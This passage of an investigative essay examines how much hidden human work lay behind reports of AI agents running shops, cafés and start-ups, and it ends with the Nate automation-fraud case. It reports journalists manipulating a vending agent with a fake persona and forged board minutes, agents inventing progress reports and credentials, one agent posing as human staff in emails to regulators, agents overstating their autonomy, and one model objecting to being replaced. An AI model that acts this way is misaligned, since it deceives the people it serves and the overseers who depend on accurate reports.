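Readers cannot tell how much of this work there was, because Anthropic has not published a dated list of its edits. Its profit chart marks a few changes, such as the customer-tracking software and the new machines, but Anthropic also says that it kept revising the set-up throughout and that there was no clean break between the phases. A dated list would show whether people were still helping to manage the shop during the profitable months by rewriting its instructions, or had already built something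 that could run with less of their help.

Some input also came from outside the project team. The acknowledgements thank two people for keeping the shelves stocked in their own offices, and two others for "some sales advice". Anthropic doesn't say what the advice was, or whether it went to the agents or to the people designing them.

### Why the profits are hard to credit to the agent

The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart from Anthropic that shows heavy weekly losses in April and May 2025 and consistent weekly profits from October. Graham told CBS News that the shop had "lost quite a bit of money", which is consistent with the chart because a few months of profit may not have covered the earlier losses.

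However, too much changed over the same period to say what caused the improvement. Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, while adding the tools, procedures and chief executive. It also added an agent named Clothius to design and sell branded goods, and opened machines in New York and London. The chart combines those machines' results with San Francisco's. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it much easier to sell metal cubes at a profit. Anthropic says it also helped that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

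Anthropic credits the procedures more than Seymour, the AI chief executive, and suspects that the business made money in spite of it. The Decoder repeats this ranking. The ranking is plausible because it comes from people who watched the shop every day, but they never tested the new model with the old tools, or the old model with the new tools, on similar customers. Experiments that vary one kind of help at a time would better separate these effects.

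Anthropic also doesn't explain whether it deducted Andon Labs' hourly fee for physical labour from the profits in its chart. It almost certainly didn't deduct the cost of the time that people spent on prompts, tools and rescues. At $20 an hour, ten hours of such help would cancel out a weekly profit of $200.

Anthropic has not published how many hours people worked or how many times they intervened, and it has released only excerpts from the logs. These omissions are strange given why it ran the experiment. Anthropic said in June that the economic value of AI models depends on whether they can work "for days or weeks without needing human intervention". It charted how much money the shop made but never reported the longest period the shop ran without help.

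### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

By late 2025, Anthropic's employees had largely stopped trying to trick Claudius, so Anthropic looked for customers it did not control. In mid-November it began a trial in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, where the journalist Joanna Stern looked after the machine for three weeks. Andon Labs built the hardware and handled the set-up. Stern's article in the Journal, *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), is more specific than Anthropic's account about what a person had to do.

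The machine was a cabinet with a fridge attached. It had no locks and no sensors, and without sensors Claudius depended on a person to tell it what had arrived. Stern received the deliveries, stocked the shelves and logged the contents. She also mounted a makeshift security camera on top. In the first version, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, Stern also had to approve each purchase. In the second version, which ran on Sonnet 4.5 and included Seymour, Claudius could place individual orders of up to $80 by itself.

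That spending power doesn't match Anthropic's statement that Claudius had no access to a payment interface. The newsroom may have had a different set-up from Anthropic's offices, or Claudius may have been free to order while someone else paid. Neither account addresses the difference. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313* dates Stern's article to 18 December 2025, the day Anthropic published its second report.

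Nearly 70 journalists joined the chat, and the first version of Claudius soon gave in to them. One persuaded Claudius, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a two-hour event where everything would be free. Another cited a made-up company rule and told it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, which it gave away. It was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

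The Wall Street Journal presents those purchases as Claudius's mistakes, but they seem to date from the first version, when a human had to approve every purchase. If that rule applied, Stern or someone else let them through. That would be reasonable for a journalist who wanted to see what the agent would do, but the agent would then not be solely responsible for the losses. The AI Incident Database summary says that the system "approved inappropriate purchases" and doesn't mention a human approver. The newsroom later returned the PlayStation, which was a further human correction.

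At first, the second version rejected price cuts and special requests. Then a reporter produced forged board minutes that suspended Seymour's authority and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour that the minutes looked like fraud, and Seymour asked for proof. After the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the minutes and everything was free again.

This version had the newer model and the AI chief executive that Anthropic's own shop used during its profitable autumn. The newspaper's shop still collapsed, which suggests that the profits at Anthropic depended partly on gentler customers or on staff who stepped in. At Anthropic, a colleague stopped the onion contract and the overseers reversed the vote. Stern doesn't mention anyone at the newspaper overruling the agents to restore the prices. But the trial was short and the journalists were trying to break the machine,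 so it is weak evidence of how much help the shop would need with ordinary customers.

Lichtenberg's account of a later newsroom trial has less detail about what people did. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune editors and reporters asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy items for the attendees. According to Lichtenberg, Vendo refused requests for firearms and didn't accept a forged letter from the hotel as genuine. But it lost track of several orders when dozens of requests came in at once, and recorded some items as bought when they were not. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. Lichtenberg doesn't say who paid for them or whether anyone at Andon Labs had pointed out the missing orders. If someone had, people were partly responsible for the last-minute recovery.

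## Andon Labs' store and café, as described by the owners and by reporters

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two businesses, Andon Market in San Francisco and Andon Café in Stockholm. The press has often described both as running without people. Good Morning America told viewers that Luna, the store's AI, had "complete control" and that the founders could sit back and observe. In a photo caption, Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) called the café "entirely run by an AI chatbot", with a human barista following orders. Andon Labs claims only that there are no human "decision-makers", but reporters have found people making decisions too.

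### Andon Market

The store opened on 1 April in the Cow Hollow district. Luna could choose what to sell, but people had already chosen the location and agreed to the rent. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The lease was probably the store's largest financial commitment, since the rent comes to $270,000 over the three years, nearly three times the $100,000 that Luna had to spend.

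Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the store's chief executive, but Andon Labs obtained the necessary permits, according to a summary of the article by the Ukrainian outlet Bzh. Business2Community's *AI-Informed Dismissal* also reports that Andon Labs helped with permits and physical work.

Luna seems to have done much of the remaining set-up. It advertised jobs on Indeed and held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off. It turned down several applicants, including physics and computer science students, because they had no retail experience. It also arranged rubbish collection and a security system, found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone and paid them. If the accounts are accurate, Luna, rather than a person, made these ordinary management decisions, but the accounts come mainly from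 Andon Labs' launch post and staff.

Andon Labs' team also handles personnel matters. Bzh reports that when Luna cancels a shift, the team sorts out the worker's pay. Because the company guarantees that pay, cancelling a shift may not save the store money.

When Luna gets stuck, it can turn to people at Andon Labs. News Anyway names Leah Stamm, a company employee, as Luna's main human contact. A separate system continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks a rule. Staff can then step in over Slack, but Luna can act before anyone reads the alert, so the system is not an approval gate.

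At least one of Luna's decisions was corrected within weeks of the opening. According to Bzh, Luna had scheduled too few workers for the busy weekend period, and the staffing changed after a discussion with the team. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* opens with a picture of stocked shelves and staff on shift, and states that "No human made those decisions." That may be broadly right about the stock, since Luna ordered too many scented candles and apparently nobody stopped it, but the staffing change makes it less convincing about the shifts.

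The founders may also have decided to leave price tags off the store's goods. Customers have to pick up a telephone receiver attached to an iPad and ask Luna what things cost. According to the Shop! Association, a retail trade body summarizing a New York Times report, the founders explained this as a way to make customers interact with Luna. If the idea was theirs, they put the experiment ahead of sales, since a shopkeeper who only wanted a profit would probably have put prices on items such as the store's $28 mug.

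### Andon Café

The café opened on 18 April, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026). PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Andon Labs also signed the lease here. The café's website names Vectorview AB as its operator, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*. Mona's instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the operational details by itself, according to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026).

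Andon Labs told Euronews that Mona had secured permits, designed the menu, found suppliers and recruited staff. The recruitment claim has some outside support. According to the Greek site Newsbeast, the barista Kajetan Grzelczak told the news agency AFP that he first took the job advertisement for an April Fool's joke, then got the job after a 30-minute interview with Mona.

Mona did apply for the permits, but PYMNTS reports that the agent impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. This is the opposite of hidden labour, because the agent passed off its own work as human. Officials may have answered more readily because they thought they were dealing with a person, so Mona's success doesn't show that an agent writing under its own name could have obtained the same permits.

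Baristas also had a say in the menu. Grzelczak has said he is free to add his own items, according to Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*. When Mona failed to order bread in time, the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Newsbeast reports that orders go either through Mona or with the help of employees, but it isn't clear whether this means orders for supplies or customers' coffee orders.

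Mona's purchases are the best evidence that people mostly left it alone. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, four first-aid kits, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed this to Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Once an earlier order drops out of the window, Mona can no longer take it into account. A person checking each order would probably have stopped some of these. But someone may have seen the orders and let them through, since napkins are cheap and the company wanted to learn how Mona would behave.

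The table compares what people and agents did in the two businesses.

| Function | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | Andon Labs signed it | Andon Labs signed it |
| Permits | Andon Labs obtained them | Mona applied, sometimes posing as employees |
| Hiring | Luna interviewed and chose staff | Mona interviewed and chose staff |
| Legal employer | Andon Labs | Presumably Vectorview AB, the operating company |
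| Starting budget | $100,000 from Andon Labs | About $21,000 from Andon Labs |
| Range or menu | Luna chose it | Mona designed it and baristas changed it |
| Help when stuck | Stamm and colleagues | Baristas, at least with kitchen problems |

### Money and the meaning of a budget

Andon Market had lost about $13,000 by the time of Bloomberg's report on 23 April. Luna estimated that the store needed to make about $500 a day to break even, and the rent is about $250 a day. Luna told KTVU that the store could turn a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the store had still not made a profit in mid-August, and News Anyway reports the same for mid-September.

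The café started more strongly, with 50 to 80 customers a day in its first week and 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,700) in sales in its first two. But in May, the Associated Press (2026) found that the café had made just over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of its starting budget. By 12 November, it was recording fewer than 10 purchases on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). On many days, running the language model cost at least as much as the café took in.

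The café was still open six months after the Associated Press found its budget nearly gone. Sales of fewer than 10 items a day could hardly cover rent and a barista's wages, so Andon Labs has presumably put in more money. If so, the $21,000 was not a firm limit on what Mona could lose. A person decided to keep the café open when an independent business might have closed, and that mattered more than any decision about the menu.

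### Luna's statements about itself

Luna told NBC News that it had signed the store's lease, but an AI agent has no legal standing to enter a contract. In its post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna wrote that Andon Labs "gave" it a real lease. The mistake has nevertheless spread. In September, the web page for *World's first AI store manager*, an episode of Kim Komando's US radio show, said that Luna had used its $100,000 to sign a lease.

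Luna has also contradicted itself about who is responsible for the store. In its post, it wrote that it owned the outcomes and that any failure of the store would be its own. But when Sherwood News asked whether it should receive pay or equity, Luna answered that Andon Labs had built it and its infrastructure, "so they own the outcome". The store's website calls Andon Market San Francisco's first "AI-owned" boutique and quotes "Luna, Owner". Legally, the store is a subsidiary of Vendings and Stuff, which Andon Labs owns outright.

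Luna may not have been trying to deceive anyone. When someone asks a language model what it has done, the model writes a plausible answer based on the text available to it. If that text doesn't include who signed the lease, the model may guess, and an agent that introduces itself as the owner is likely to guess that it signed. An agent's account of its own autonomy is therefore weak evidence, even when it sounds candid. Outsiders could catch Luna's claim about the lease because only a person can sign one, but they have no similar way to check its claim that nobody approved an order of greeting cards.

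### The request for a log

Commenters on Hacker News, an online forum popular with programmers, asked for better evidence than Luna's own statements. One proposed that Andon Labs list every interaction between its developers and the model, and state which decisions people had steered and which the model had made without influence from staff or from its instructions. Another agreed and wrote that, in their experience, agents need frequent human intervention to do what Andon Labs described.

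Part of this request cannot be met, because a language model's instructions influence everything it does. A list of what staff told Luna, and when, is much more realistic. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders say they are "monitoring every interaction" and "analyzing the traces" to learn how much autonomy an AI can responsibly hold, so they probably already have most of the necessary records. One Hacker News commenter had heard that the company was building a page where the public could view the records.

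In a post written 13 days after the opening, Luna acknowledged the request but gave examples instead of a log. It wrote that it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals to sell local art on consignment, and changes to employees' schedules that week without a human approving them first. It also wrote that it had reported a broken checkout tool to "the Board".

These examples may all be true, but Luna selected them and Andon Market published them in Luna's voice. They also cover less than the commenters asked about, because "No human approved those decisions first" leaves out advice people gave beforehand and corrections they made afterwards, such as the one to the weekend staffing. The word "Board" makes the help sound more distant than it was. Luna wrote that it asks the Board or the staff for help with physical tasks, and asks for new capabilities when it lacks them,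 whereas a company's board of directors doesn't usually fix the checkout or do odd jobs around the shop.

### The first dismissal

In the post, Luna also answered "technically yes" to whether it could fire someone, and said it would first work with an employee who performed badly. Four months later, Andon Labs announced the first case it knew of in which an AI boss had fired a human employee. The company's write-up of 14 August, which several outlets quote at length, shows how much people did to bring about the firing.

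The rule that the employee broke came from a handbook that Luna wrote after a person asked whether the store had basic workplace rules, according to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further lateness could lead to reduced hours or dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook.

One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts and on one Sunday, while working alone, opened the store 68 minutes late. Luna excused the lateness each time, and once told the employee not to rush because the store would open when they arrived. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report by The Decoder, Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. This is another reason to be careful with logs, because one based on Luna's own notes would have missed most of the late arrivals.

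Andon Labs raised the matter by asking Luna to search its memory for the handbook. After finding it, Luna proposed a verbal warning. It considered dismissal premature because no earlier formal step was on file, but said it was ready to go further "if you see cause I'm underweighting". Andon Labs then told it that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place. According to Business2Community, a human manager also asked Luna to assess whether the employee was still a good fit.

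Luna now recommended "parting ways" with the employee. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to Pirate Wires (2026), Luna had said it would be best to tell the employee in a conversation, which meant a person would do it.

People raised the lateness, sent a second message with information that led Luna to dismiss the employee instead of giving a warning, and had the final say. Without the first message, Luna would probably have gone on excusing the lateness. Andon Labs acknowledges that Luna "needed a nudge from us", but "nudge" understates the second message, which gave Luna new facts just after it had offered to be stricter. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, writes that the people who started the project seem to have led Luna to its decision.

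Before the final decision to fire the employee, people had already decided that the employee's record needed attention and what Luna should know about it. Andon Labs' account, in which Luna made the judgement and people only checked that it was acceptable, describes only the last step. It has some merit there, since Luna could have kept to its proposal of a warning and the final review may have been light. Petersson told Business Insider that the company would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical, but saw no need to because the firing was warranted.

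Reports disagree about the earlier conversations. Stan writes that Luna had spent months issuing progressive warnings and arranging extra training. Mint reports that Luna issued no warning, which fits Luna's statement that it had found no formal step on file. Business2Community describes the conversations as "offline", so people at Andon Labs may have held them in person. That would mean people had been managing this employee alongside Luna for some time, whereas Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Luna as in charge of everything from hiring to vendor relationships. Alternatively, Luna may have given the warnings and forgotten them too. A dated record of who spoke to the employee would settle the question.

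It also isn't clear which model made the recommendation. Stan reports that Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mint names Claude Opus 4.8, and News Anyway reports that Luna was running on Claude Fable 5 in July. All three could be right if Andon Labs changed the model over the summer, but each change would be further human input.

The intervention does not seem to have made Luna better at handling lateness on its own. In July, which News Anyway places after the dismissal, an employee opened the store 91 minutes late and Luna logged "no issue". Luna also quickly recommended a replacement for the dismissed worker, a candidate who had missed their first interview. Andon Labs replayed the dismissal scenario with seven leading AI models. Such a test can show how other models respond to the same situation, but not whether they would have noticed the problem without being asked.

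In a rare account from someone who works under Luna, a part-time employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his manager "a damn near non-entity". He is only one worker, but his description suggests that the store's staff may be making many everyday decisions themselves because nobody else is. Neither Luna's notes nor Andon Labs' messages would record those decisions.

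Shorter accounts omit many of these details. The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, states that the AI fired the employee for repeated lateness. A researcher using such entries to count autonomous dismissals would include this one.

### Protected staff and a controlled experiment

Andon Labs answers ethical criticism by describing the store as a controlled experiment. Everyone who works there has guaranteed pay, fair wages and full legal protections, and in the company's words, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone." The founders say they don't want to build a chain of AI-run shops. They expect other people to run such businesses anyway, and would rather be first and study what happens.

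"Controlled" here seems to mean supervised. In a scientific experiment, it usually means there is a comparison, such as a similar store with a human manager or a second Luna that received no help. Andon Market has neither, and its customers know that an AI manages it, which attracts some and puts off others. The store can therefore show how an agent fails, but not how much of the result is due to the people behind it.

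The protections also make it harder to claim that Luna is in charge. One Hacker News commenter pointed out that if Luna can fire people, their livelihoods do depend on its judgement, but if people vet its decisions, the experiment is weaker than Andon Labs suggests. Another suggested that Luna could remove someone from the store while Andon Labs kept paying them to do other work. This would let the agent make a real staffing decision without putting anyone's income at risk, but the commenter doubted that the company had arranged this.

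Andon Labs chose to have people review the decision in the one dismissal so far. That was surely the right choice for the employee, because Luna had forgotten its own rules and lacked information about earlier conversations. But the company can't use the same case to show both that its workers are safe from an AI's judgement and that an AI fired one of them by itself.

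## HurumoAI and the AI Village, two ventures observed from inside

Most of what outsiders know about the staff's work at Andon Market comes from Andon Labs. Two other ventures give a closer view of the people behind the agents. The journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI and recorded what running it involved. AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do, lets the public watch the agents work in its AI Village.

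### The people at HurumoAI

Ratliff started building HurumoAI in June 2025 and told its story in the second season of his podcast, Shell Game. The company had five agents. Kyle was chief executive, Megan ran sales and marketing, Ash ran product development, Jennifer handled personnel and Tyler worked in sales. They built Sloth Surf, a web app for procrastinators. Someone about to waste half an hour on videos can have an AI agent watch them instead and email a summary.

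At least two people besides Ratliff worked on HurumoAI, although another podcast, Pioneers of AI, introduces it as a company where he "is the only human".

Maty Bohacek, a Stanford undergraduate who does AI research, helped Ratliff build the scaffolding. The Online Journalism Awards entry for *Shell Game* lists him as technical adviser. In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), Ratliff explains that they joined several platforms so that each agent could email, chat, make phone calls and keep its own memory. The memory was a Google document listing everything that had happened to the agent, which the agent consulted in every conversation. Kyle's grew to about 300 pages. Bohacek kept helping after the set-up. Shell Game's *Launch* (2026) describes weekly video calls in which he and Ratliff usually ended up discussing whatever was going wrong.

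The other person was Julia, an intern who worked on social media. Ratliff wanted to see how the agents would manage a human, so an AI video avatar interviewed the candidates and Megan supervised Julia once she was hired. Ratliff said in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up* that the agents would give Julia a task and then forget they had. Rock-Torcivia's *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (2026) reports that Jennifer once sent Julia 11 Slack messages in a minute, and that Megan fired her by voicemail and then wrote to her as if she still worked there. Ratliff watched all this while "fretting over when and how much to intervene", according to the description of Shell Game's *Welcome Aboard* (2026).

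Bohacek guessed that Julia had understood the agents' weaknesses and was exploiting them. If so, she may have contributed very little, even though she was the company's only human employee. Bohacek held no job there but contributed a great deal, so counting employees would misrepresent who did the work.

Ratliff contributed more than either of them. The table sets out how he, Bohacek and the agents divided the work.

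| Function | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Named it and wrote the code | Decided that it should be built around AI agents |
| Investors | Found contacts, wrote the pitch and sent it | Asked for the campaign and suggested its angle |
| Video calls | Talked to investors | Connected Kyle's avatar to Zoom |
| Hiring | Interviewed candidates and supervised the intern | Decided to have a human intern |
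| Memory | Added to their own documents | Built the system and removed falsehoods |
| Publicity | Wrote a press release and LinkedIn posts | Made a podcast about the company |

How much Ratliff had to do depended on the task. When he asked Kyle to approach investors, Kyle searched the web, made a spreadsheet of more than 100 names and emailed everyone on it. Ratliff says Kyle can do this kind of job from one prompt in 15 minutes. He also left the agents' pitch deck unedited because he wanted them to be responsible for it. Sorting customers' product suggestions was much harder to delegate. The agents tended to start work on any suggestion they received without considering whether it was a good idea, and Ratliff found that delegating tasks of this kind took him longer than doing them himself.

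Some people also refused to deal with an agent. One investor left a video call with Kyle after asking to speak to the founder, and another hung up. The head of Lindy, the platform Ratliff had built the agents on, was just as indignant when Kyle turned up to a meeting, but later had a long and friendly conversation with Ratliff.

### Idling and running on

Ratliff and Bohacek had thought the agents might build the company by themselves within a week, or even within five minutes. Instead, Ratliff told Clearer Thinking, "they just sit there unless you trigger them." Ratliff set up many triggers, which could be emails, Slack messages or calendar alerts.

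These triggers complicate any count of human input. Ratliff plainly prompts the work when he messages Ash to ask for an update, but if he sets a calendar alert once, it can wake Ash every Monday to work apparently unprompted. A stranger's email can wake an agent too. After the launch, the agents made appointments with users who reported bugs and phoned them, without Ratliff's involvement. The description of Shell Game's *Kyle vs. the World* mentions a webinar that Kyle signed up for "all on his own". Kyle showed real initiative in the sense that no person chose the webinar, though an incoming email may well have prompted him to sign up.

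The agents could also trigger each other, which led to the opposite problem. Ratliff once joked on Slack about a company offsite. The agents began to plan it, and each message prompted the other agents to reply. They exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours and used up $30 of credit.

Accounts differ on how this ended. Rock-Torcivia writes that Ratliff shut the agents down, but Shell Game says that they used up their credit. Ratliff was there, so his podcast is the better source. If it is right, a log of interventions would have no entry for one of the company's most obvious failures, because the spending limit, rather than a supervisor, would have stopped the agents.

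Ratliff responded by changing the prompts, for example by telling the agents to contribute only once or twice to certain conversations. He had to anticipate many such cases, including strangers asking for confidential information, which the agents would otherwise hand over in an attempt to be helpful. After about six months, he reported that the company ran fairly calmly, and attributed this to his own better understanding of which prompts and triggers sent the agents "spiraling".

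### Invented progress reports

Idle agents sometimes reported progress when they had done nothing. One called Ratliff to say that the company had tested its product with 200 users, which was completely untrue. Ash gave a detailed report that mobile performance was up 40%, though no development work had taken place. Kyle claimed that HurumoAI had raised a seven-figure investment.

The memory system made these inventions last. Early on, Ratliff asked Kyle about its background, and Kyle made up a Stanford degree and jobs at two earlier start-ups. The answer went into its memory document, so Kyle repeated it whenever the subject came up, and each repetition was recorded too. Ratliff periodically had to go through hundreds of pages of the agents' memories to remove falsehoods. This intervention changed what the agents would treat as true in later conversations. The memory documents are therefore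 a poor record of the company's work. Before Ratliff cleaned them, they credited the agents with work that nobody had done, and afterwards they understated how often the agents had got things wrong.

Ratliff gave Scientific American an offhand estimate that "like, 10 percent" of what the agents told him was completely made up. Rock-Torcivia quotes him without the "like", which makes the figure sound firmer. Still, a rate of about that size would create a lot of work, because if one report in ten is false and the false ones sound like the others, the founder has to check all ten. Rock-Torcivia writes that this constant checking made more work for Ratliff, which the agents' output would not show.

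### Viewers and staff in the AI Village

The AI Village is less like a company than HurumoAI is, but its agents have taken on business tasks such as raising money and running competing merchandise stores. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, had proposed giving 100 agents a computer each and streaming what they did. AI Digest started the Village in 2025 with four agents, which ran for about two hours a day. Their task was to choose a charity and raise as much money as they could. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that they raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium.

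Viewers could write to the agents in a shared chat room. Their influence was part of the design, and Binksmith asked in *Introducing the AI Village* whether they would help or hinder. They often hindered the agents by getting one to make arcade games, another to watch cat videos and a third to teach mathematics in Spanish. AI Digest had to start moderating the chat earlier than planned. But people also helped the agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most successful fundraiser, wrote a thank-you email to donors and invented an address to send it to, and a person had to point out that the address did not exist. Tekofsky calls this person only "a human", so it could have been a viewer or a member of staff.

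The staff made several decisions that a manager would make in a business. They urged the agents to stop writing documents and do something else. When GPT-4.1 kept producing false reports about the other agents' activity, the staff prompted it to go to sleep. They also replaced three of the four original agents with newer models during the run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had told a viewer that it did not want an upgrade and promised to improve, but the staff replaced it on the 23rd day.

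The staff also usually decide what the agents work on. According to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, they assign a new goal every one to four weeks, and set 16 in nine months. The agents chose the goal that followed the first fundraiser, which was to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. Their event in San Francisco drew 23 people, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*. Staff also step in when an agent gets stuck. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped, when it was actually clicking in the wrong places, and it needed help, according to AI Digest.

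In 2026, AI Digest ran a second fundraiser to see how newer models would do "with full autonomy this time around" (AI Village, *More capable AI, less money raised*, 2026). The agents raised $510 from 17 donors, about a quarter of the 2025 total. The difference does not measure the value of the missing human help, because the models and the charity had changed too. The agents also spent part of the campaign posting on platforms for other AI agents, where they were unlikely to find donors.

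People still shaped the second campaign. *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, a post by the agent gemini-3-1-pro, mentions a "strict rule from our human admins" against unsolicited outreach. The rule was considerate towards the public but probably reduced donations. Someone complained that the campaign's thank-you messages felt dishonest because the agents had not written them personally, and AI Digest reports that the agents acted on such feedback. One donor had verified an agent's social media account by posting on X. Closing the chat room to viewers removes only one way of influencing the agents, who still receive comments and help through other websites.

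Yet gemini-3-1-pro wrote in *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders* that the team was working "entirely on our own". The admins' rule shows that this was an exaggeration, much like Luna's claim to have signed a lease.

AI Digest describes human help with examples like these rather than counts. Its public timeline lists the agent hours spent on each goal, but the human hours or messages for each goal would be more useful for judging autonomy.

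### The insider and the public record

Ratliff could report work that no outsider would have noticed. An investor on a video call saw Kyle sitting in an office, but didn't see that Ratliff had to use a virtual camera because the avatar could not join Zoom directly. A customer of Sloth Surf would have no reason to suspect that someone was deleting false memories from the chief executive.

But Ratliff was also the founder and the narrator, with a journalist's interest in a good story. When Sloth Surf launched, he prompted the agents to hold a party. He found the result dull, so he raised their temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, and ran the party again. The agents then talked nonsense, as if drunk. Ratliff tells his listeners what he did, but someone who heard only the second party could easily take it for spontaneous behaviour. He argues that in other people's experiments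 too, including Anthropic's vending machine, nobody can tell how much of an agent's behaviour is "a stage play" unless the full prompt is public.

His reporting also affected the company's results. Sloth Surf had a couple of hundred users before Shell Game's new season came out and 2,000 by mid-November. Downloads of the agents' own podcast rose from dozens to 5,000 within a month. Ratliff credits Shell Game with raising the company's profile, so part of this growth came from his work on a successful show. A start-up with the same agents but no famous founder would probably have attracted fewer people.

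The AI Village's record is easier to check than HurumoAI's. For instance, Tekofsky writes that the first fundraiser lasted 30 days, while a summary on AI Digest gives 38. The figures may reflect different ways of counting, and anyone can check them against the replay. People outside HurumoAI have no similar way to confirm how the offsite conversation ended.

But few people will make the effort. The first fundraiser produced 60 hours of footage on each of five channels, one for each agent's computer and one for the chat, so watching it all would take 300 hours. The Village has since grown to 27 agents running for eight hours a day (Kozobarich, *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*), so one day now produces 216 hours of agent activity. AI Digest's own staff used automatic summaries to find patterns in the first run. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also took part in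 the Village as an agent, wrote some of the summaries on the public timeline, and they carry a warning that they may be inaccurate. A summary that leaves out a viewer's hint would make the agents look more independent than they were.

The footage also doesn't show what staff do elsewhere. If they repaired an agent's tool overnight, viewers would see only that it worked the next morning. Staff also discuss which goal to set or which model to replace, and their decisions affect the agents more than most messages in the chat.

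Because the record is long, a researcher could sample it by picking six of the first run's 60 hours at random, counting the human messages that changed what an agent did, and multiplying by ten for a rough total. This would work for frequent events such as viewers' requests but would probably miss rare ones such as the replacement of a model. Staff could keep a dated diary, as Ratliff was well placed to do, listing every rare event and their own work off screen.

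## Hidden workers found by prosecutors, regulators and reporters

Ratliff knew how much human work went into HurumoAI because he did much of it himself. At a few other companies, outsiders found out because investigators obtained internal records or insiders talked to reporters. These companies sold supposedly automated services, such as a shopping app and a drive-through ordering system, but none of the services was an agent managing a business.

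The hidden workers mostly did routine tasks, such as filling in a checkout page, whereas the main question about Andon Market is whether people made management decisions. Most of the conduct also predates the agents that run today's shops, so the figures are weak evidence of what current models can do. But the cases show how a company can define a rate that excludes human work, and which records can expose the omission.

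### Nate

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018. Its app promised to let people "skip the checkout" on any shopping site. A user would tap "buy" on a pair of sneakers, for example, and AI was supposed to choose the size, enter the address and payment details, and confirm the order. In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced one charge of securities fraud and one of wire fraud against him (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him in parallel. Saniger denies the criminal charges and the case has not reached trial, so the government's account of what he did and knew is unproven.

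According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), a pitch document for investors described Nate as "able to transact online without human intervention". In February 2020, an employee of a prospective investor asked how often "a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied that "success ranges from 93% to 97%", and that it was above 99% for the customers and sites Nate was targeting. He said he was considering only "the automation piece" and leaving out problems such as declined cards. But a success rate doesn't measure human involvement, because workers can also complete orders by hand, and a company with no automation can therefore have a high success rate.

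The SEC alleges that people, most of them contractors in the Philippines, were completing virtually all of Nate's orders by hand at the time. The investor put in $4 million about five weeks after Saniger's reply. In June 2021, an employee who worked on automation told Saniger on Slack that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That month, Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares.

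The U.S. Attorney's Office also puts Nate's automation rate at "effectively zero percent" and says the company used hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center. A center in Romania later supported them, according to *The First Real Test* (2026), a review of such cases by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that defends clients against the SEC.

The complaint is less exact than these figures suggest. In different paragraphs, it says that "most" or "most, if not all" orders needed manual processing around the time of the 2021 funding round, or that "few if any" did not. Its only figure for the actual rate comes from the Slack message, and it doesn't state which orders or dates that figure covered. The SEC has little need for a more precise number, because Saniger's claim of 93% to 97% would have been false even if the true rate had been 50%.

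Nate had an internal dashboard showing the automation rate. Saniger allegedly restricted access to it and told employees to keep the rate secret, calling the data a "trade secret". The SEC adds that he told the engineers working on automation not to report their progress to other employees. If this is true, many of Nate's staff could have told a reporter in good faith that the app was automated. An employee's account of how autonomous a system is may therefore be weak evidence unless the employee has seen the records.

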